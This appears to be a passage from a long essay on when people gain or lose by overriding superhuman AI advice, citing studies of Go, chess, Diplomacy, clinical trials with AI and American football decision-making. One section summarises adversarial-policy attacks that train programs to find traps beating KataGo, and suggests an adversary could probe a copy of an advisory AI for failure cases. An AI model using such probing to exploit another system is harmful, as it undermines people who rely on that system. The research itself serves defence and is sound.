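with the engine estimating both chances. The median gap was 1.7 percentage points and the average 3.5. But each player makes about 108 moves in a game, so a client who always preferred their own judgment would lose far more than one who balked once. Since the average is twice the median, a minority of the moves must account for much of the loss. The client would need to know which refusals were the expensive ones.

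When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue surprised the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he accused IBM of cheating and stood by the charge for nearly 20 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly by making enormous bets, sometimes about $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Dharna and colleagues quote Libratus developer Noam Brown as saying that many top players had ignored this strategy because they associated it with very bad players.

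The foreign minister could object to the oracle's concession on the same grounds, since a novice might give something away before talks begin. But a bet or concession that is foolish in most situations can be excellent in a few.

### How Go professionals came round

A year after move 37, the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a newer version of AlphaGo and said that computers had shown that humans were "completely wrong" about Go. Professionals then changed how they played. For *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used an engine to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play improved comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

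After superhuman engines appeared, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 percentage points of winning chance and novel moves improved by 1.11 points. A novel move is the first in a game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the database contained. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than other moves on average, and this gap shrank to 0.09 points. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

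The players did more than memorise the engines' answers. About 60% of all their moves differed from the engine's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, even though by then nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before.

Seeing AlphaGo win does not seem to have been enough. In a 2020 paper, Shin and colleagues separated two periods. From March 2016 to October 2017, professionals could study AlphaGo's games but not the program itself. After that they had free engines such as Leela Zero, with tools that displayed the engine's candidate moves, its predicted continuation and each side's chance of winning. A player who disagreed could try another move and see how the engine would exploit it.

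South Korean men serving in the army were a comparison group, because they had little time or equipment to study with engines. In the first 50 moves of a game, the gap between players and the engine shrank by 0.278 points more for players with access to the free engines than for those in the army. In the AlphaGo period, the difference was 0.076 points, which could easily be chance.

The researchers conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning much more than from its actions. This is plausible, but the estimate for the AlphaGo period is so imprecise that an effect as large as the later one falls within its margin of error. Besides showing their reasoning, the free engines also let players ask about their own games as often as they liked, instead of studying a fixed set of someone else's.

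Leela Zero's "reasoning" was a sequence of predicted moves, not an explanation in words of why a move was good. A strong player could follow the sequence to the end and judge the result. The prime minister could ask the oracle for a similar forecast of the talks, but would be no better able to judge it than the four pages about the neighbour's factions.

Players may have taken the new style further than they can handle. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence began rising after 2008, when engines were still weaker than professionals, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high. Modern professionals leave more fights unresolved at once, as engines do. But in balanced positions, the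 professionals' error rate climbs steadily through the late middle of the game, while tournament engines seem to keep theirs low.

### Learning from an engine and obeying one

Professionals are not allowed to consult an engine during a game, so these studies measure what people learned from superhuman advice between games, not how much they rely on it. Some of the best evidence on reliance comes from players who cheated.

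In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used an AI program in an online Go match against a leading player, in a tournament with $175,000 in prizes. Shin and colleagues found that the player's first 50 moves differed from the engine's by an average of 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in the player's other 51 matches. At the time, the website Chess.com was closing more than 500 accounts a day because their users were getting help from engines.

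This counts against premise 3. Thousands of people were following moves they often could not have found or explained, and organisers had to forbid it. They needed no persuading to trust the engine, because everyone knew by then that it was better. But cheats have already decided to rely on a machine, and they act alone. A prime minister who did the same would have to persuade the foreign minister, the ambassador and a ministry to go along.

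### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess players had less to gain from the newest engines, perhaps because they had already been training with superhuman ones for years. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found steady improvement over four decades. But the neural-network engines that appeared in the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players' decisions, at least by 2021. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, nevertheless said in 2019 that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, had made his style of play very different.

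Some of what AlphaZero had learned was still missing from human chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal calculations for patterns that influenced its choice of moves. They kept those that were new to human play and teachable, meaning that another AI could learn them from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in them and tried new positions. Their choices matched AlphaZero's more often after they had studied its moves.

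So advice that nobody can explain at first can sometimes become understandable later. But the researchers selected concepts that could be taught, and AlphaZero may have others that cannot. The study also had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from practice.

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move as a possibility and then chose another. They had considered the right move and judged it worse, so hearing it from an adviser might not have changed their minds.

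### When humans stopped adding anything

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted chess in which people play with the help of computers. In the freestyle tournaments of the 2000s, teams could combine any number of humans and engines, and for a time good teams were stronger than engines playing alone. *The Rise and Fall*, an unsigned online history, says the humans steered the game towards positions that suited their team's engine and decided which engine to believe when several disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat both a powerful machine alone and a strong player who used a machine badly.

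That advantage did not last. As engines improved, humans who overruled them were increasingly likely to replace a better move with a worse one. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over each move, nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. If human judgment still improved on the engines' moves, we would expect players with better judgment to win occasionally. The draws don't prove that humans contribute nothing, however, since perfect play by both sides may well lead to a draw.

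Chess players could see this happening because they could pit teams against engines and count the wins. A government has no similar way to compare a cabinet that edits its AI's advice with one that simply follows it. Ministers whose changes once improved the plans could therefore keep making changes for years after those changes had begun to do harm.

### Advice in a game of negotiation

Diplomacy is closer to the prime minister's problem than chess or Go is. Seven players control European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, 2024) turned Cicero, a strong Diplomacy program, into an adviser for 41 people in 12 games. On each turn, a player was randomly given suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both or neither.

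| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Cicero also took part as a player and won eight of the 12 games, yet experienced players accepted only about one in 16 of its suggested moves. Novices, who had never played before, accepted about a third. The advice seems to have helped them a great deal. In four of the five games in which novices received both kinds of advice, they finished with more territory than they started with. The researchers estimated that advised novices played about as well as experienced players.

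The acceptance rates probably overstate how much players resisted the advice. Experienced players said the advice often matched what they already planned to do, which left them nothing to accept. The figures for the West Point cadets had a similar problem. Players also had good reasons to ignore some of the advice. Earlier research had found humans better than Cicero at communication, and players who received only message advice did slightly worse. The suggested moves sometimes attacked a power the player wanted as an ally.

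Gu and colleagues found that reading the advice could help players even when they didn't follow it. A suggested attack, for example, may alert a player to a weakness in their own defences. An oracle's owners could therefore benefit from recommendations they reject, and the acceptance rate would not measure that benefit.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, made a more deliberate refusal. It concerned an opening played by Diplodocus, another program, which plays a version of Diplomacy without communication. As Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built fleets and left its border with France weakly defended. France could have attacked, but most players did not because they saw a Germany with fleets as no threat. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that experienced players, himself included, could probably improve their average results with this opening. He still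 won't play it in full, saying, "I hate the idea that I could be throwing away a game".

Zijlstra understands the strategy, has seen it work and believes it is better on average, so none of the usual explanations for discounting advice applies. He prefers consistent results and has adopted a milder version of the program's approach, with some success. Preferring consistency loses points over many games. It is easier to defend in a prime minister, who gets only one negotiation and cannot make up for a disaster later.

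### Fast results and clear winners

Even the slowest of these changes in opinion happened under conditions that governments lack. A game of Go ends within hours, with a result that both players accept. The Korean professionals in the 2020 study played an average of about 170 recorded matches each, several times the 35 comparable decisions needed to tell a good oracle from mediocre human advisers. They could also test an idea against an engine at home, where losing had no consequences.

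Competition also pushed professionals to learn from engines, because those who refused soon faced opponents who had learned, and lost to them in public. States have rivals too, but a country can follow a mediocre foreign policy for decades without anyone proving that a better one was available. Even with these advantages, Go professionals took until late 2017 to improve much, and an equally open-minded cabinet might need several generations.

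### Blunders by superhuman engines

An engine can beat every human in ordinary play and still have weaknesses that a human could exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then surrounds it, and KataGo fails to protect the ring until it is too late. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to do this without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

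KataGo's developer responded by training it on examples of the trap. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others: nine rounds of training against attackers that kept adapting, and a different kind of neural network. For each defence, the researchers were able to train a new attacker that beat it, usually with a variation on the same trap.

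Letting KataGo search longer did not solve the problem either. Its network from May 2024 lost 56% of games to one attacker even when it examined about 65,000 possible continuations before each move, roughly a thousand times as many as it needs to play at a superhuman level. Another attacker got an earlier version to give away two stones for no reason, with disastrous results.

It is unclear whether current versions of KataGo are safer. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, and no later published work seems to show a version that withstands newly trained attackers.

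These flaws give an oracle's owners a reason to second-guess it, because amateurs easily learn to recognise the trap and could save the stones by overruling the engine. But giving away two stones and playing move 37 both look like mistakes, and an amateur who overruled every move that looked like a mistake would lose the brilliant ones too. Checking the engine's confidence would not help much, since the flaw lies in how it evaluates the position. A second engine might not help either, since five other superhuman programs fall for the same attack, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

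Ordinary opponents rarely find such weaknesses by chance, and Tseng and colleagues' attackers found them by playing huge numbers of games against a copy of KataGo. A hostile government that obtained a copy of the oracle could search in a similar way for situations in which its advice fails, then try to bring one about. The oracle's owners would get no warning from its excellent record against everyone else.

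## Overriding a better judge: physicians with AI and AI alone

Whether overruling a strong Go engine helps depends on the move, and the same is true of each piece of advice an AI gives physicians. Several medical trials have scored physicians without AI, physicians with AI and the AI alone on the same cases. We can use their results to estimate how much of the AI's advantage physicians gain when they use it.

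### When an override helps

An override is a human decision that differs from the machine's recommendation. Overriding improves accuracy only if the human is right more often than the machine *in the cases the human overrides*.

Suppose an AI recommends a suitable treatment for 90 of 100 patients. A physician follows it for 80 patients and overrides it for 20. The AI was right about 16 of those 20, while the physician's own choices are right for 6. (For at least two patients, both treatments would have worked.) The number of patients who get a suitable treatment is then

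90 − 16 + 6 = 80,

which is ten fewer than if the physician had always followed the AI. If the physician would have got 70 right without the AI, the hospital will see an improvement from 70 to 80 and may never notice that it lost half of the edge.

The same physician could have beaten the AI by choosing more carefully which recommendations to override. If the physician had overridden 10 recommendations, of which the AI had 4 right and the physician 6, the total number correct would have been 92.

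The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a physician to improve on its answers by overriding them. An AI that is right in 99 of 100 cases leaves only one mistake to correct. If each case has a single right answer, a physician who overrides the AI in five of those cases will replace at least four right answers with wrong ones and correct at most one mistake.

Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Suppose an AI attributes ten patients' chest pain to indigestion, the physician orders a heart test for each of them anyway, and one turns out to be having a heart attack. The physician disagreed with the AI ten times and was wrong nine times, but was right to order the tests. A prime minister could likewise defend refusing the concession because failure would do more harm than success would do good. But if the oracle's advice already accounts for that harm, the prime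 minister would be counting the same risk twice.

### The gap in the early studies

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps, without knowing which group a physician was in. The median score was 74% for physicians without GPT-4, 76% for those with it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

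By these figures, the physicians gained 2 of the 18 points available, or 11% of GPT-4's advantage. The true share could easily have been zero or almost half, since the margin of error for their gain ran from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4's own score came from only three attempts at the six cases.

GPT-4 was more helpful for decisions about treatment. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 physicians answered questions about five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. They took nearly two minutes longer per case, according to BIDMC's *Better Together* (2025), an account from one of the hospitals involved. Graders saw potential for mild or moderate harm in 3.7% of the GPT-4 group's answers, compared with 5.3% of the other group's, but potential for severe harm was nearly the same. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in a short review of these trials that physicians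 with GPT-4 still did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

Radiologists showed a similar gap with an older kind of AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2023), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, sometimes with an image-recognition program's estimate of the probability of each condition. The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing the program's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to them, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

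Medicine is not unusual in this respect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The result depended heavily on which one that was:

- When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone.
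- When the AI was better, the combination beat the people by 0.74 but fell short of the AI by 0.54.

The last two figures add up to an AI lead of about 1.28 standard deviations, and people gained about 58% of that. This calculation is rough because Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the two figures separately.

One set of experiments in their analysis illustrates the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, people are worst at judging when to override superhuman advice.

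*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic. It re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included experiments that told participants the right answers as they went along. When participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, people and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations, although the margin of error included zero. When they got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two, by 0.31. No experiment had varied feedback at random, so the difference may have other causes. If feedback is the cause, the prime minister still has little reason for optimism, because he or she would get pages of explanation and hardly any feedback.

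### Newer systems and newer models

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians the same cases Goh and colleagues had used. They also used GPT-4, but instructed it to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the clinician's and point out where the two disagreed. Clinicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when the AI responded to their finished answers and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%, but its lead over the assisted clinicians could be due to chance.

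| Study | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Share of edge realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% | 78% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The AI alone performed about equally well in both medical trials, so the improvement probably came from how the clinicians and the AI worked together. Familiarity with AI may also have helped, since 39% of the clinicians in the later trial used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one.

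The gap between physicians with AI and AI alone has persisted with stronger models. A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial from April 2026 with GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models at the time. In the trial, 101 physicians each received six cases based on questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. They wrote a plan for each patient without AI, with GPT-5.4 or with any tool they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but physicians who used it still scored below leading models working alone.

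If the physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did. They would also have outscored GPT-5.4's answers to them, because they had thought of things that GPT-5.4 missed.

Some of this gap may come from the scoring. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if a physician implied it without writing it down, and physicians writing for colleagues may leave a lot unsaid. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was very strict about this, though it was equally strict with the AI models.

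*RareLens* (2026) reports the same pattern with a system for diagnosing rare diseases. The system greatly improved physicians' performance, but they still did worse than the system alone. So the gap persists in 2026, though good design can apparently make it small.

The best evidence that AI can help physicians in practice comes from breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they did not raise more false alarms. For the patients, this improvement matters far more than whether the AI could have done even better.

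But the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so we can't tell how much of the AI's advantage the radiologists gained. If the AI alone would have found 87% of the cancers with no more false alarms, they gained about half of its advantage, but if it would have found 78%, they did better than the AI alone.

### Where the edge goes

Goh and colleagues suggested several reasons why their physicians gained so little, including poor prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that their trial tested none of them. Later studies give a better idea of what goes wrong.

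Wu and colleagues read the physicians' conversations with GPT-5.4 and found many good recommendations that the physicians had left out of their plans. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that experienced radiologists are especially likely to ignore correct AI advice when it contradicts their first diagnosis.

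In their own experiment on personal finance, Wolczynski and colleagues found that people who considered themselves experts accepted less of an AI's advice over time, even though all of it was appropriate. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes gave no advice. They think that repeatedly comparing the advice with one's own judgment is tiring. The foreign minister might therefore be more receptive to an oracle that spoke only on the few questions where its advice was likely to help most, though the government would lose any benefit from its other advice.

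**Accepting wrong advice.** *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians occasionally replaced a correct diagnosis with an AI's incorrect one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, consulting the AI after answering lowered clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised them in 52. On those figures, preventing clinicians from ever changing their answers would have done much more harm than good.

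Physicians may have prompted the AI poorly. In the first trial, GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined, while the physicians wrote their own. In the trial with GPT-5.4, physicians who used the AI sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. But sending more messages does not seem to be enough on its own, since physicians who sent more did no better.

People can also bias an AI's answer by revealing what they think. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's view. But in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. If the prime minister asks the oracle for its opinion of the ambassador's plan, its advice may be closer to that plan than if it had not seen the plan.

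**Counting the same evidence twice.** This mistake explains how the radiologists could move towards a more accurate program and not become more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues describe their reasoning in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a patient has a condition divided by the probability that the patient does not:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from one's own evidence).

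For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the AI's evidence counts only for what it adds to the reasoner's own. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so *b* was smaller than *d*. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make anyone's decisions worse, because it still moves people in the right direction, though not far enough. Double counting evidence can move them too far. Suppose a condition has a 50% probability before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist notices a shadow and raises the probability to 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1. The AI also estimates 75%, entirely because of the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 75%, but someone who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence will multiply the odds, getting 3 × 3 =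 9 to 1, or 90%. Even if *b* is only 0.5, the result is 84%.

A cabinet could easily do the same. If the oracle and the ambassador both base their prediction that the neighbour will back down on the same intercepted message, their agreement is much less reassuring than it looks.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to let either the radiologist or the AI decide a case alone, and rarely best to show the radiologist the AI's estimate. A government could likewise decide in advance which kinds of decision to leave to the oracle and which to leave to ministers, but it may have too short a record to tell which kinds the oracle makes better than ministers do.

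### When the human knows more

Overrides can be valuable when people have information that the machine lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71% of the time. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.8% overall. They lowered it for products in decline but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where the tool had little history to learn from.

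The retailer could therefore have gained by allowing overrides only for newer products. This would have been hard to see from the average, which suggests only that merchants should stop making overrides.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe a study of warehouses run by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where an algorithm recommended a box for each order. Some workers overrode it to use a smaller box because they knew that certain items fold or compress, which the algorithm did not account for. Others switched to larger boxes, perhaps because these were easier to pack, and seem to have had a different goal rather than better information.

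Novelty favors human judgment only if people have relevant information that the machine lacks. The merchants presumably had such information about new products. The prime minister's advisers might reasonably argue that an unprecedented concession is like a new product, and that human judgment should count for more because the oracle has few past cases to learn from. But the cabinet may have no more experience of such concessions than the oracle has, in which case novelty is a reason to trust both less.

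### What the test cases leave out

The most serious objection to the medical trials is that a written case leaves out much of what a physician knows. Goh and colleagues warned against using their results to justify diagnosis by AI without physicians. Clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case, so even GPT-4 "alone" had a lot of human help. The trial also did not test how well anyone interviews a patient or decides what to look for. An oracle would need similar help from diplomats and intelligence officers, whose reports already reflect their views about what matters.

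In the radiology experiment, the AI saw only the X-ray, while the radiologists sometimes also saw the patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. This extra information reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Agarwal and colleagues then used a statistical formula to combine the radiologists' estimates with the AI's. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the combination scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists' estimates therefore contained useful information that the AI's lacked, but the formula combined the two better than the radiologists did.

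Trials with patients who are present can answer the objection more directly. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes one at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then assessed the plans without knowing which ones the AI had influenced. With this design, an AI plan that fits the notes but not the patient is less likely to be rated well. But the trial compares health workers with and without AI, so it does not measure what they lose by overriding it.

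Some of what people know is also easy to pass on. A physician can tell the AI that a patient cannot afford a drug, and a minister can tell the oracle about a private conversation with the neighbouring country's president. If the recommendation stays the same, the minister can no longer defend an override by saying that the oracle lacked this information, and would have to argue that it gave the conversation too little weight.

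This doesn't work for knowledge that people can't put into words. An ambassador may correctly sense that a counterpart is bluffing without being able to say why. A hospital could test such hunches by having physicians record each one before the result is known and counting how often the hunches beat the AI. But an ambassador's hunch about the concession would be as hard to test as the oracle's advice.

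## Fear of blame: statistical analysis in professional sport

The physicians and merchants who overrode good advice mostly seem to have thought they knew better. But people can also refuse advice they believe, if they would be blamed more for failing after an unusual decision than after a normal one. Professional sport is a good place to look for this behavior, because coaches make the same few decisions thousands of times in public, and statisticians can estimate which choice wins more games.

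### A manager who believes the numbers

Suppose a manager can use normal tactics, which win 50% of matches, or strange ones, which win 60%. The manager accepts both figures. After a defeat, the owner dismisses the manager 2% of the time if the tactics were normal and 4% of the time if they were strange. The risk of dismissal per match is then

normal tactics: 0.5 × 2% = 1.0%

strange tactics: 0.4 × 4% = 1.6%.

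A manager who mainly wants to keep the job will choose the normal tactics, although they lose more matches. In general, let *p* be the chance that the normal choice succeeds and *q* the chance that the strange one does, and suppose that a failure is *k* times as likely to end the manager's career if the choice was strange. The normal choice is safer for the manager whenever

*k* > (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*).

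Here the right-hand side is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so a little extra blame is enough. If the strange tactics won 90% of the time, *k* would have to be above 5. Fear of blame is therefore less likely to make leaders reject a superhuman adviser's advice, because that advice seldom fails.

For a prime minister, though, *k* could easily be above 5. Suppose that ordinary negotiations fail half the time and one failure in ten brings down the government, while a failed concession made on a computer's advice always does. Even if the oracle is right 90% of the time, conceding carries a 10% risk of losing office, compared with 5% for ordinary negotiation. The model leaves out the rewards for success, which might tempt an ambitious leader to take the risk.

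### Kicking on fourth down

In American football, the team with the ball has four plays, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it is still short after three, it usually kicks, either punting the ball far downfield to its opponents or, if it is close enough, trying a field goal worth three points. It can also "go for it" and run a normal play. The team keeps the ball if it gains the remaining yards, and otherwise the opponents take over at that spot.

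Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used 732 professional games from 1998 to 2000 to work out which choice was better. He first estimated what it is worth, in points, to have the ball at each place on the field. This value is the number of points the team can expect to gain before the next situation, plus the value of that situation:

*V*(now) = expected value of [points + *B* × *V*(next)],

where *B* is 1 if the team still has the ball and −1 if its opponents have it. Since each value depends on the others, Romer estimated all 101 together. He used only first quarters, when teams have little reason to play for the clock or the score. Teams had gone for it too rarely to show how well it worked, so he judged their chances from third-down plays.

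Two yards from the goal line, a field goal attempt is almost certain to score three points, and going for a touchdown has about a three-in-seven chance of scoring seven. Both choices average about three points, but a failed touchdown attempt leaves the opponents in a poor position next to their own goal line. Romer estimated that going for the touchdown raised a team's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. Teams in these games faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

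Over the whole field, teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average. They went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 where kicking was better. Romer estimated that these choices lowered a team's chance of winning by roughly 2.1 percentage points per game, a loss of slightly more than one win every three seasons. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a later estimate of about 0.4 wins lost per season.

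This advice was much easier to accept than an oracle's would be. Understanding it takes only school arithmetic in the clearest cases, and anyone could check it against past games. If coaches still refused it, leaders might not follow an oracle's advice even if it were made easier to understand and verify.

### How much blame it takes

Romer gives figures for a team that needs one yard and is 35 to 40 yards from its opponents' goal line. If the team punts, it wins about 51% of the time. If it tries for the yard, it succeeds 64% of the time. It wins 57% of games after succeeding and 47% after failing, which is about 53% overall. Yet teams in this position kicked about half the time.

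A coach who goes for it loses after a successful attempt in 0.64 × 0.43 = 27.5% of games and after a failed one in 0.36 × 0.53 = 19.1%. A coach who punts loses 49%. If a defeat after a failed attempt does *k* times as much damage to the coach's career as any other defeat, punting is safer for the coach when

0.275 + 0.191*k* > 0.49,

which is true once *k* is above about 1.13. So little extra blame is enough because critics hold the failed attempt responsible for the whole defeat, although it lowered the chance of winning only from 51% to 47%.

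Marginal Revolution's *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004) suggested that blame explains why teams punt too often. People see a failed attempt at a first down, but not the first down a team might have made if it hadn't punted. The Baseline Scenario (2009) similarly criticized commentators for calling a good decision bad whenever it doesn't work out.

Romer was less sure. He accepted that coaches might suffer more for unconventional failures than they gained from unconventional successes, but that imbalance would entrench any convention, and it doesn't explain why the existing one was cautious. He thought coaches might simply be mistaken, because they relied on experience and intuition and had no reason to expect mathematics to help. He proposed to test this by seeing whether the caution persisted, as it would if it reflected what coaches or fans wanted, or gradually faded as data and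 analysis improved, as it would if it was a mistake.

### The change since 2000

Several partial counts cover the seasons since then. NBC Sports' *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020) and Fox Sports give figures for fourth downs with one yard to go. NFL Football Operations' *Going for it on Fourth Down Becoming the New Norm* (2020) gives figures for those with five yards or fewer to go. *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) looked at cases where its models clearly favoured going for it.

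| Season | Situation | Teams went for it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | First quarter, going for it better on average | 10% | Romer |
| 2017 | One yard to go | under 50% | NBC Sports |
| 2018–2022 | Going for it clearly better | 49% | Brill and colleagues |
| 2019 | Five yards or fewer to go, outside the most critical moments | 26% | NFL Football Operations |
| 2020, first weeks | One yard to go | 69% | NBC Sports |
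| 2024 | One yard to go | 71% | Fox Sports |

Total fourth-down attempts have kept rising. PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* counts a record 30.75 per team in 2025, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. Punts fell from 4.2 per team per game in 2023 to 3.5 in 2025, according to NBC Sports' *Punts are at an all-time low*, though new kickoff rules and longer field goals explain part of the drop.

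By Romer's test, the coaches had been mistaken. But the test can't rule out fear of blame, because blame depends on what other coaches do. A failed attempt looks reckless when hardly anyone goes for it but unlucky when most coaches do, so *k* falls towards 1 as more of them go for it. Fear of blame could therefore keep coaches following a bad convention for decades, until they abandon it within a few years.

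Sandholtz and colleagues tried to infer coaches' attitudes to risk from their decisions between 2014 and 2022. A cautious coach might, for example, judge each option by how it would turn out with fairly bad luck, and ignore the average result. Coaches' choices fitted this kind of reasoning, though the coaches became more tolerant of risk over the period. They also took more risks in their opponents' half than in their own, where a failed attempt is most likely to lead to points for the other side. These findings are consistent with fear of blame, but the method assumes that coaches choose correctly given their attitude to risk, so it can't distinguish a frightened coach from one who misjudges the odds.

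Coaches are still blamed when a gamble fails. In January 2026, in a game for a place in the Super Bowl, Denver's coach, Sean Payton, passed up a short field goal to try for the one yard his team needed. The attempt failed and Denver lost 10–7, a margin of one field goal. The subtitle of the Associated Press' *Sean Payton's gamble* (2026) calls it the decision that "derailed" the team's hopes. Sports Illustrated's *NFL Fans Crushed Sean Payton for Costly Fourth Down Decision* (2026) points out that Denver had other chances to tie the game. It also cites a ranking that put Denver fourth from last at going for it when analytics favoured doing so, which suggests that coaches now face some criticism for being too timid as well.

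### Buying players

Baseball front offices, which choose a club's players, faced a similar problem. Clubs paid well for hitting but too little for drawing walks, although both put a player on base and count towards on-base percentage. Bill James and other outsiders had been writing about such errors since the late 1970s, and around the turn of the century the Oakland Athletics, a club with little money, began buying undervalued players over the objections of their scouts. Michael Lewis told the story in *Moneyball* (2003). The economists Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer compared players' salaries with what their skills contributed to winning, and reported in 2006 that clubs had underpaid for getting on base but that the gap had closed by 2004.

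Prices for undervalued players corrected quickly even though many insiders remained unconvinced. Lewis wrote for ESPN in 2006 that baseball people had generally dismissed his book, Moneyball. A few clubs can raise the price of these players by bidding against each other, without persuading the other clubs. Until they do, the other clubs' disbelief keeps the players cheap. Decision-makers also face less blame here, because a hitter's value emerges over hundreds of plate appearances and no single failure stands out.

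Competition worked less well in the football draft, in which teams take turns choosing new players and can trade their turns. Cade Massey and Richard Thaler (2013) found that teams gave up far too much for the earliest picks, and could usually have got better value by trading one for several later picks. Massey and Thaler attributed this mainly to teams' overconfidence in their ability to tell a future star from the next-best player. Fear of blame may have contributed, because a general manager who trades away the chance to pick a future star faces years of criticism.

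### What changed minds

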